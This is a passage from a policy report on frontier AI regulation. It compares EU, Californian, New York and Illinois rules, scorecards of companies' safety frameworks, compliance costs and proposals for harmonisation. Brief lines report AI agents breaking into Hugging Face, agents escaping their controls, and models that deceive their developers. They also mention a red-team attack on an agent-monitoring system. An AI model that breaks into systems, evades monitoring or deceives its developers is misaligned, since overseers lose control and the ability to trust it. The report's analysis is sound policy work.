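The EU Code covers more kinds of harm, but the American laws include a type of near miss that the Code may leave out. A developer that used only one definition would fail to report some incidents, so it has to watch for every event on either list and meet the shortest deadline that applies. The rules differ but don't conflict, though complying with both takes a good checklist and someone on call at weekends.

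The most direct conflict over secrecy arises when a foreign regulator seeks access to a model. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive blocking access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who are not US citizens. The AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations of models on the European market. While such a directive applied, a developer would break American law by giving the Commission's staff access and could break European law by refusing. To avoid breaking either law, the developer would need an exemption from one government or would have to keep the model out of Europe.

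Access for outside evaluators creates a milder version of the problem. The Code suggests giving them versions of a model with minimal safeguards and a view of its internal activity, but it also requires signatories to protect models from insiders. Each extra person with access could leak or steal something. The Code therefore calls for deep access only as far as security allows, and Illinois lets developers keep auditors on the premises and restrict copying. These compromises are sensible, but they leave the developer to judge how much access is safe, so a company that dislikes scrutiny can easily cite security as a reason to limit it.

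Publication requirements can also conflict with trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate Californian law that makes companies reveal what data they train on, arguing that the datasets were valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it allows redactions. But the more developers redact, the weaker the law becomes, and the public can't check whether a redaction protects a real trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Developers must keep an unredacted copy, but this helps only if someone with the legal power to obtain it asks for it.

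Illinois's broad protection for whistleblowers carries a security risk, because an employee who gives a journalist evidence of a violation might also reveal a weakness in the company's defences that an attacker could use. California steers employees towards officials and colleagues responsible for dealing with violations, who can keep such details private, but an employee whose warnings they ignore may have good reason to go public. A developer can comply with both laws by not retaliating against employees who take either route, but it then needs an internal channel that works well enough for employees to try it first.

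SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a contract for a military model forbids disclosing an incident, the developer doesn't have to report it to California. This removes the company's legal risk but leaves the state without information about some of the models most likely to be dangerous.

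## Whether safety frameworks can be compared

California can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but the state does not judge whether one developer's framework is better than another's. Outside organisations have tried to compare them, using different kinds of evidence. Some check whether a policy contains a given clause, some grade how firm and detailed the text is, and some also look at what the company does. Anthropic and OpenAI rank at or near the top each time, but the order of the companies below them depends on the method.

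### Which clauses a policy contains

For its December 2025 inventory, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published policies. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine set out when or how often the company will test its models. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven express an intention to get a model's best performance in tests.

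METR lists the companies that have each element but does not rank them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, appear under all nine elements. Cohere appears under the fewest, with four.

An inventory like this is easy to check, because a reader only has to find the relevant clause. But a single hedged sentence counts as much as a ten-page procedure, so six companies tie for first place even though their policies differ greatly in strength.

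### How firm and detailed the text is

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research nonprofit SaferAI marked the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them (with safeguards, for example), and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. The study gives a reason for each of the 780 marks, so readers can dispute them.

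The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scale is deliberately demanding, since it draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risk for decades. Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension because ten companies scored below 22% on it, although risk identification had a slightly lower median (16%, compared with 17%).

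Companies did even worse on some individual criteria. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list. None defined the level of risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control and zero for having an executive risk officer.

The study also calculates that a company that copied its rivals' best clause on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for analysis and evaluation. Companies can borrow governance practices from banks or nuclear operators, so a low governance score probably reflects a choice, while a low score for analysis may only mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

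Counting the frameworks that cover a topic doesn't show how well they cover it. METR found that nine policies cover the timing or frequency of tests. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve frameworks 10% or less on its criterion for testing frequency, so at least four of the nine that METR counted must have received almost no credit for their clauses.

The Oxford study by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found gaps in the companies' policies and also in the international standards used to judge them. A framework that matched these older standards perfectly could still be a poor one for frontier AI.

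### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies as a whole, not just their safety frameworks. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected public evidence on nine companies and sent each a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six domains, which together cover 37 indicators. Safety frameworks are one domain. The others include testing, current harms, whistleblowing and company structure, and plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

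Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+. The index measures conduct more than the other two comparisons do, because it includes benchmark results, safety incidents and military work. But most of its evidence still comes from what companies choose to publish, and the institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

The table puts the three comparisons side by side for the companies with published frameworks.

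| Company | Elements in METR's inventory, of 9 | SaferAI score | AI Safety Index, framework domain | AI Safety Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
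| xAI | 6 | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |

Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on the scorecard. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, the index puts Google DeepMind ahead, and an older scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework has more explicit threat scenarios and firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also include factors outside the framework, such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better.

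xAI's position is odder. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, finished above it overall although neither has published a framework. Even in the framework domain they received a D-, one step below xAI. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulations, so a grade for a company's framework can partly be a grade for the law it works under.

### How a change of weights reverses two companies

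Which of Meta and Google DeepMind ranks higher can also change within a single study. These are their SaferAI scores on the three dimensions other than governance.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 |

If the three count equally, both companies average 23.3. If analysis counts for half and the others for a quarter each, Meta wins:

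Meta: (0.25 × 23) + (0.5 × 27) + (0.25 × 20) = 24.25

Google DeepMind: (0.25 × 22) + (0.5 × 21) + (0.25 × 27) = 22.75

If treatment counts for half instead, Google DeepMind wins:

Meta: (0.25 × 23) + (0.25 × 27) + (0.5 × 20) = 22.5

Google DeepMind: (0.25 × 22) + (0.25 × 21) + (0.5 × 27) = 24.25

Both choices are defensible. Readers who think safeguards mean little until a company has said how much risk it accepts would prefer the first, and those who care mainly about the safeguards would prefer the second.

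In the full study, governance breaks the tie in Meta's favour, by 15% to 12%. But raising the weight of treatment from a quarter to a third, and splitting the rest equally among the other three dimensions, would be enough to put Google DeepMind slightly ahead.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the four dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on all four, so it ranks higher under any weighting. The same is true of OpenAI and every other company except Anthropic and G42. A lead of this kind is much more trustworthy than a gap of one point.

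### Who chose the weights, and whether graders agree

SaferAI's researchers weighted the individual criteria by their own judgement. The criteria come from an earlier paper that three of the study's six authors helped write. The study discloses that SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. This doesn't prove bias, but a company advised by the people who designed the test would probably do well on it.

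One researcher first marked three of the dimensions, and another marked governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the marks consistent, but it doesn't show how much two people would differ if they marked the frameworks separately. Small differences could matter. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's overall score, and two such changes would roughly close the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

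METR and SaferAI treated at least one clause differently. METR does not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its commitment to halt, the joint highest mark on that criterion, but called the commitment heavily hedged. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and careful readers could disagree about whether that counts as a condition for halting.

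The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, and not every reviewer grades every domain. It keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half gave a B and half gave a D.

The six domains count equally, even though each contains between four and ten indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, a framework indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information-sharing indicator. One of the information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which reveals something about openness but little about danger.

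Letter grades also exaggerate small differences in score. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C in July, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. Anthropic, at 2.66, was 0.04 short of a B-.

### Vague promises and precise ones

A scoring system that rewards ambition could give a vague, sweeping promise more credit than a modest one that a company will keep. SaferAI partly guards against this by scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". But it scores whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it.

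For example, Anthropic scored 100% for specifying when it would repeat its tests, and Naver scored 90%. Yet Naver promised tests every three months, while Anthropic had lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024. Anthropic made that change after finishing one round of tests three days late. It reported the lapse itself, and the lapse was visible only because Anthropic had committed to a specific interval.

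The marks for outside audits raise a similar doubt. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance and seeking expert advice. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42's compliance audits may well be procedural too, so Anthropic could have scored lower partly because it stated this limit explicitly.

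Companies further from the frontier can also make promises more easily, because they may never have a model dangerous enough to require keeping them. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility. On 16 of their 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI received the highest mark.

SaferAI also scores what a framework says without checking whether the company follows it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. This had no effect on its score. Conversely, a company with good internal practice but a thin framework would score badly.

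### How long a score lasts

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic issued five more versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes would probably lower its marks and others raise them. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, for which Anthropic had shared the top mark. Version 3.2 strengthened governance by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Only rescoring the whole policy would show the net effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the percentages given here are for the older frameworks.

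The index became outdated even faster. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades on 7 July, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect the next day. Later that month, agents from OpenAI, which had just ranked first in the index for risk assessment, broke into Hugging Face.

Comparing versions of the same framework can show how a developer's commitments have changed. SaferAI compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the newer one was less specific in several places. The earlier version used twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate its threshold for AI research, while the newer one mentions only "historical rates". The newer version also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to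 "may" throughout one revision and dropped a commitment to outside tests of its safeguards.

Comparing a company's framework with its earlier versions avoids the problem of weights, because the reader can see which sentences changed, though not why. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may be correcting a badly calibrated promise or simplifying its public text while its practice stays the same. They contrast these unexplained changes with version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, for which the company gave extensive reasons.

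Besides tracking revisions, a reader has to check which document was scored. SaferAI scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its Frontier Compliance Framework because the policy was more comprehensive. But Anthropic wrote the compliance framework for California's SB 53, so its best-known score applies to promises that the state mostly can't enforce.

### What a regulator, a customer or an investor can conclude

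A regulator can use these comparisons to find missing subjects and unenforceable wording. If one company has published a firm commitment to annual outside audits, a rival will find it harder to argue that no company could make one. The regulator should still check that the first company has carried out the audits. A regulator can't infer from a high score that the remaining risk is acceptable, or from equal scores that two companies accept the same risk, since their thresholds and tests differ.

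Evidence of how developers behave usually requires inside access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading Anthropic's policy could not have revealed them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five companies, so evidence of this kind is still missing for most of the developers in the table. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which may produce more such evidence. The auditors' findings will be comparable only if they ask similar questions and can publish the answers.

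Safety frameworks are less useful to customers than they look. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that won't leak patients' records. User privacy is one of nine indicators in one of the index's six domains, so if all were weighted evenly, it would determine less than 2% of a company's overall grade. The hospital would learn more by testing the product with its own kind of data. Comparisons of how models behave would also be more relevant to it than the grades. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with models whose weights anyone can download doing worst.

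An *investor* can read a framework to judge what it might cost the company, for example by halting development or delaying a release, and how easily management could avoid those costs. A vague framework may spare the company some fines, but it gives no assurance that the company will avoid a disaster that costs far more. Neither a percentage nor a letter grade can be converted into a probability of a fine or a disaster.

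None of the nine companies appears to have published a reply to its July grade, though investors and customers might learn more from such replies. xAI did not answer the survey for this edition, after answering it for every earlier one. The nearest thing to an exchange concerns Anthropic's promise to pause, which the index recommends restoring. Anthropic had explained in February why it dropped the promise, and in April, after readers asked for clearer wording, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That addition does not specify when Anthropic would have to pause, which is what the reviewers wanted to know.

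## Effects on innovation and competition

The differences that make safety frameworks hard to compare may also cost developers money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of digital regulation is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Complaints like this can mix up the effect of having rules at all with the effect of having rules that differ.

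If every American state copied California's SB 53 word for word, developers would not face a patchwork of different state laws, but they would still have to write safety frameworks and report incidents. A single national law would also end the patchwork, but complying with it could cost more than complying with all the state laws it replaced.

Europe already has a single law, the AI Act. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) collects industry objections to it, including an open letter in which more than 160 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. They were objecting to the law's strictness, which more uniform rules would not change. The letter is also a prediction by people with a stake in the outcome, and the companies named are better known for using AI than for building frontier models.

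### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

Economists have measured both effects in other industries. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) found that when restrictions on an industry rise by 10%, the number of firms of every size falls by 0.5%. Employment falls by 0.6%, but only at small firms.

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) examines the effects of several US federal agencies overseeing the same issue, using the text of the Federal Register to measure the overlap. This overlap raises a firm's costs and lowers its productivity, profitability and growth. It also discourages new firms from entering an industry and makes small ones more likely to leave. Inconsistency between agencies accounted for more of the harm than duplication. A university summary, Drexel LeBow's *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, adds that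 the evidence is consistent with firms having to hire extra staff.

This is good evidence that differences between rules are harmful in themselves. It covers federal agencies and ordinary firms, so it can't show how large the harm is for frontier AI, but it does suggest which differences matter more. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a coherent regime with shared scope, definitions and core duties. Complying with all three should therefore mostly involve duplication, which is less harmful than inconsistency. The gap between American and European definitions of a reportable incident looks more like inconsistency.

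Privacy law is a closer analogy, but the best-known cost estimate is weak. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that 50 state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. The total would exceed $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small businesses. The publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that favours a single federal law. The model measures how the earnings of a state's industries changed after privacy laws passed, and uses this to project the cost of 50 different laws (ITIF, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More*, 2022). Only a few states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, so most of the total is extrapolated.

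ITIF's figure for privacy laws also can't be applied to frontier AI, because those laws cover a large part of the economy, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies. If eight companies each spent $10 million a year on compliance, the total would be $80 million, less than a thousandth of ITIF's lower annual figure.

Estimates of the gains from harmonizing rules are also uncertain. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that compatible frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. That range is wide, and it covers AI services in general rather than frontier AI specifically.

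### What compliance is likely to cost

One itemized estimate for large general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted strict rules, priced the most demanding draft then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it counted three costs:

- *Internal testing* needs five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, or about €362,500.
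- *Outside evaluation* costs about €101,000, on the assumption that the model fails the first time and needs a second evaluation.
- *Documentation and quality management* cost €360,000, whatever the size of the model.

The total compliance cost is about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of nearly €2 billion. The larger model needs 33 times the investment but only 1.7 times the spending on compliance, so most of the compliance cost is fixed.

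These percentages are probably too low. The draft predates the Code of Practice, which calls for a safety framework and incident reports, and the investment figure includes chips that a developer can reuse for later models. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion for a large developer. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, The Future Society puts compliance at 0.42% of investment. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be about 4%.

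*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher estimates, in which compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. These two figures can't both describe a frontier model. The Future Society puts investment at the EU threshold at €234 million, so €400,000 would be less than 0.2% of the investment, while 17% would be about €40 million.

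The figures make more sense for "high-risk" applications, such as software for screening job applicants. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year. That could be a serious burden for a small software company. The Code of Practice gives no cost for frontier models, noting only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

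In the United States, the closest official estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report to the department every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, spread over at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists use for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

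Industry associations called the estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500. Official estimates have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, but their answers for the first year varied widely, from 280 to 1,140 hours.

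No comparable estimate appears to exist for the three state frontier laws. For now, claims that they are cheap or ruinous rest on assertion.

### One regime and four: an invented example

Suppose complying with one regime costs $4 million a year. Of this, $3 million pays for core work, such as testing models and writing the framework. The other $1 million pays for local work, such as registration, filings and lawyers who know the jurisdiction.

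In this example, Dogwood, an invented developer with revenue of $20 billion, and Birch, a start-up with revenue of $100 million, face the same costs under the EU, California, New York and Illinois regimes. The example initially leaves out the revenue limits in the state laws.

If the regimes share definitions, a developer can do the core work once:

$3 million + (4 × $1 million) = $7 million

If they don't, it has to do the core work again for each regime:

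4 × ($3 million + $1 million) = $16 million

| | Annual cost | Share of Dogwood's revenue | Share of Birch's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regime | $4 million | 0.02% | 4% |
| Four regimes, shared definitions | $7 million | 0.035% | 7% |
| Four regimes, no shared definitions | $16 million | 0.08% | 16% |

Birch's 16% in the last row consists of 4 points from having rules at all, 3 from dealing with three more authorities, and 9 from the lack of shared definitions. These costs would barely affect Dogwood, which might gain from the patchwork if the expense kept companies like Birch out of the market.

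The revenue limits in the state laws change this result, because Birch earns less than $500 million and so has only lighter duties in the three states. If those duties cost $200,000 per state and the European duties cost the full $4 million, Birch pays $4.6 million, or 4.6% of its revenue, with only 0.6 percentage points coming from the state laws. For a small company with a very large model, the European rules cost much more than the state laws.

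Comparing the bill with revenue also makes the burden look heavier than it is for a start-up funded by investors. Birch spent $300 million on its training run, and even the $16 million bill would be only about 5% of that. The price of computing probably keeps more companies out of frontier AI than compliance does. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

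The effects would be worse if all 50 states had their own laws. In the Hoover Institution podcast *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin describes a "50-state tollbooth problem", like the tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. Shared definitions would let a developer use the same documents in every state, but it would still have to deal with each state separately. In the example, compliance work in all 50 states would cost Birch $50 million a year, half its revenue, if no state exempted it.

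*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm a16z, similarly argues that start-ups can't easily withhold their products from individual states or pass compliance costs on to customers. The firm has a financial interest in lighter rules for start-ups, but the argument is arithmetically sound wherever a law doesn't exempt small companies.

### Delayed and withheld releases

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer much more than compliance paperwork. If a new model would earn $1.2 billion a year, each month of delay costs up to $100 million, more than six times the largest compliance bill in the example. The actual loss would be smaller, because some customers would wait and others would keep paying for the older model.

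The EU Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days. This could delay a release if the developer starts outside testing only when everything else is ready, but running it alongside the developer's own tests might add no time.

The best-known delays of AI products in Europe happened before the AI Act's duties for frontier models applied, and the companies and regulators pointed to other laws. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main worry was whether it could legally train on Europeans' data under privacy law. Apple postponed several AI features that summer and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

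These cases suggest that regulation can delay AI products in Europe, but they are weak evidence about rules for catastrophic risk. Companies lobbying against a law also have a reason to blame it for delays.

The major restrictions on frontier models in 2026 came from both a developer and the American government. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and held back a newer model in November because of the models' capabilities. In June, the government's export control directive blocked foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable. CSIS reports that the restricted release of Mythos had also led the White House to consider requiring government review of the most capable models before release. The White House's June order made participation voluntary.

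The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wants any government attempt to restrict a model to be subject to limits, including mandatory disclosures and access to the courts. Its concern about uncertainty is reasonable, because a developer can plan for a strict law with published deadlines but not for an order that arrives without warning.

### The strictest rule and the weakest

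Critics of state laws predict that companies will have to follow dozens of different rules, and also that California will set policy for the whole country. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* calls the second outcome "the Sacramento effect" and quotes President Trump's warning that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". The two predictions are hard to combine because a developer that follows the strictest rule everywhere follows one rule instead of fifty. That developer spends more on meeting strict requirements but less on duplicate compliance work.

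The GW Regulatory Studies Center also expects many frontier developers to adopt the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's privacy regulation. But Frankenreiter, who tested for this effect in data privacy in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that a large literature assumes the effect exists even though empirical evidence is scarce.

For frontier AI, the effect probably depends on what the law requires. When a developer publishes a framework for California, people in every other state can read it, but an incident report to New York's new office informs only New York. The developer has no reason to send copies to states that don't ask for them.

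Other critics fear that weak rules will attract companies. In CyberScoop's *AI doesn’t care if it’s in California or Texas. It just runs* (2025), Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, argues that large organisations can gravitate towards the most favourable jurisdictions and design their practices around minimum standards, but he gives no data. Moving would achieve little under the three frontier laws. For example, a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would still need a framework under California's law unless it stopped serving Californian customers.

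Companies can escape a rule more cheaply by staying just outside its wording. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to circumvent as much of the AI Act as they can, while heavy fines encourage them to obey its letter. The paper calls the result "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. For example, a developer could stop a training run just short of 10^25 FLOP and spend the remaining money on computation when the model runs, which doesn't count toward the threshold.

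### Whether compliance takes staff away from safety

Kirkwood also argues that fragmented rules make teams spend more time tracking requirements than building the most important controls. This could be a problem at a frontier developer even if the cost of compliance is trivial, because few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Two of the five extra staff in The Future Society's estimate are specialist testers, and the other three handle operations and legal work. Three months from each tester adds up to half a person-year. If four regimes with different definitions each required that much every year, a laboratory with 20 such specialists would need two person-years, or 10% of their time, compared with 2.5% if the regimes shared definitions.

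Some of the time spent on compliance would still go toward safety, since some of the tests a law requires are ones a careful developer would run anyway. The clearest waste is having a specialist describe the same test again in another regulator's terms. A law that made a careless developer run its first serious test would add to that developer's safety work.

### The case for letting rules vary

Supporters of state laws often call the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea associated with the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, and CSIS applies it to frontier AI. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left out this "kill switch", and modest bills passed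 where more demanding ones failed. CSIS thinks Congress should learn from these attempts, but they mainly show what governors, legislators and companies will accept. No state has required a kill switch, so there is no evidence from the states on whether one works.

Another argument for variety is that early standardisation could lock in bad methods. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. For example, if a law in 2023 had required the quick biology tests used at the time, developers would now be running tests that no longer settle whether the risk is high.

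John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His argument is stronger for flexible rules than for rules that differ between jurisdictions, because a single national transparency law would leave developers just as free to try their own methods.

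Howell (2026) has a different emphasis in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also published by the institute. She argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. Her approach would allow another kind of useful variety, since a hospital and a bank face different dangers from the same model.

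When states adopt a policy at different times, researchers can test whether it works, but the results can take years. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used the different starting dates to compare how breaches changed in states with and without a law. It found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. The study came out five years after the last state passed its law.

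Even a slow test of this kind would be difficult for frontier AI. The same few companies sell the same models in every state, so Texas cannot serve as a comparison group for California. An essay on the legal site Lawfare points out that Brandeis meant experiments "without risk to the rest of the nation", and concludes that states should experiment with rules on how people use AI within their borders. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly argues in Nicastro's article *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* that a state policy is "no longer an experiment" once its effects spread beyond the state.

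Differences between companies may be more informative than differences between states. If one developer monitors every action of its agents and another checks a sample, an outsider could compare how often each company's agents escape their controls. But the comparison would work only if both companies counted incidents in the same way and reported them honestly, and California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents.

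## Proposals for making the approaches compatible

Developers will count incidents the same way only if a law requires it or they agree among themselves. The same is true of thresholds, tests and audits. Some proposals would change the law so that one set of rules can substitute for another. Others would give developers a common unit of measurement or create an organisation to set standards for all of them.

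### State laws that defer to federal rules

California, New York and Illinois have each written their frontier AI laws so that a federal rule could replace part of them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the procedure, which is much the same in all three. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than" the state's own. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

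California and New York would defer to federal requirements only on reports of critical safety incidents, so a developer would still have to publish a safety framework under California law even if a federal agency required a better one. Illinois would also defer on safety frameworks and independent audits.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the states have had little chance to show how they would judge equivalence. Suppose a federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident and covered more kinds of harm than the states do, but left out models that deceive their developers without hurting anyone. Seven days is stricter than California's 15 but looser than New York's 72 hours. A California official who judged the rule as a whole might accept it, while one who checked it item by item would refuse because of the missing category. New York would have reason to refuse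 over both the missing category and the longer deadline. If only California accepted the federal rule, a developer would follow that rule there and state law in New York, which is the kind of duplication the equivalence provisions are meant to prevent.

SB 53 also lets California designate a federal rule that doesn't require developers to send reports to the state. California could then still punish developers for failing to file a report, but it might never see the reports they filed.

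The provisions may help the state laws survive in court. A judge can strike down a state rule that conflicts with a federal one, even when Congress does not say that it is overriding the states. Morrison Foerster thinks this is less likely if the state already accepts compliance with the federal rule.

### Federal pre-emption

Deference lets states decide whether a federal rule is good enough, whereas under pre-emption federal law overrides even stricter state laws.

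President Trump pushed for federal pre-emption of state AI laws in an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found most burdensome. He also asked for a bill that would pre-empt state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

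The most ambitious attempt in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also reports that the freeze covers only laws related to AI development, so states could presumably still regulate how an employer uses AI to screen applicants. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would write existing federal programmes into law.

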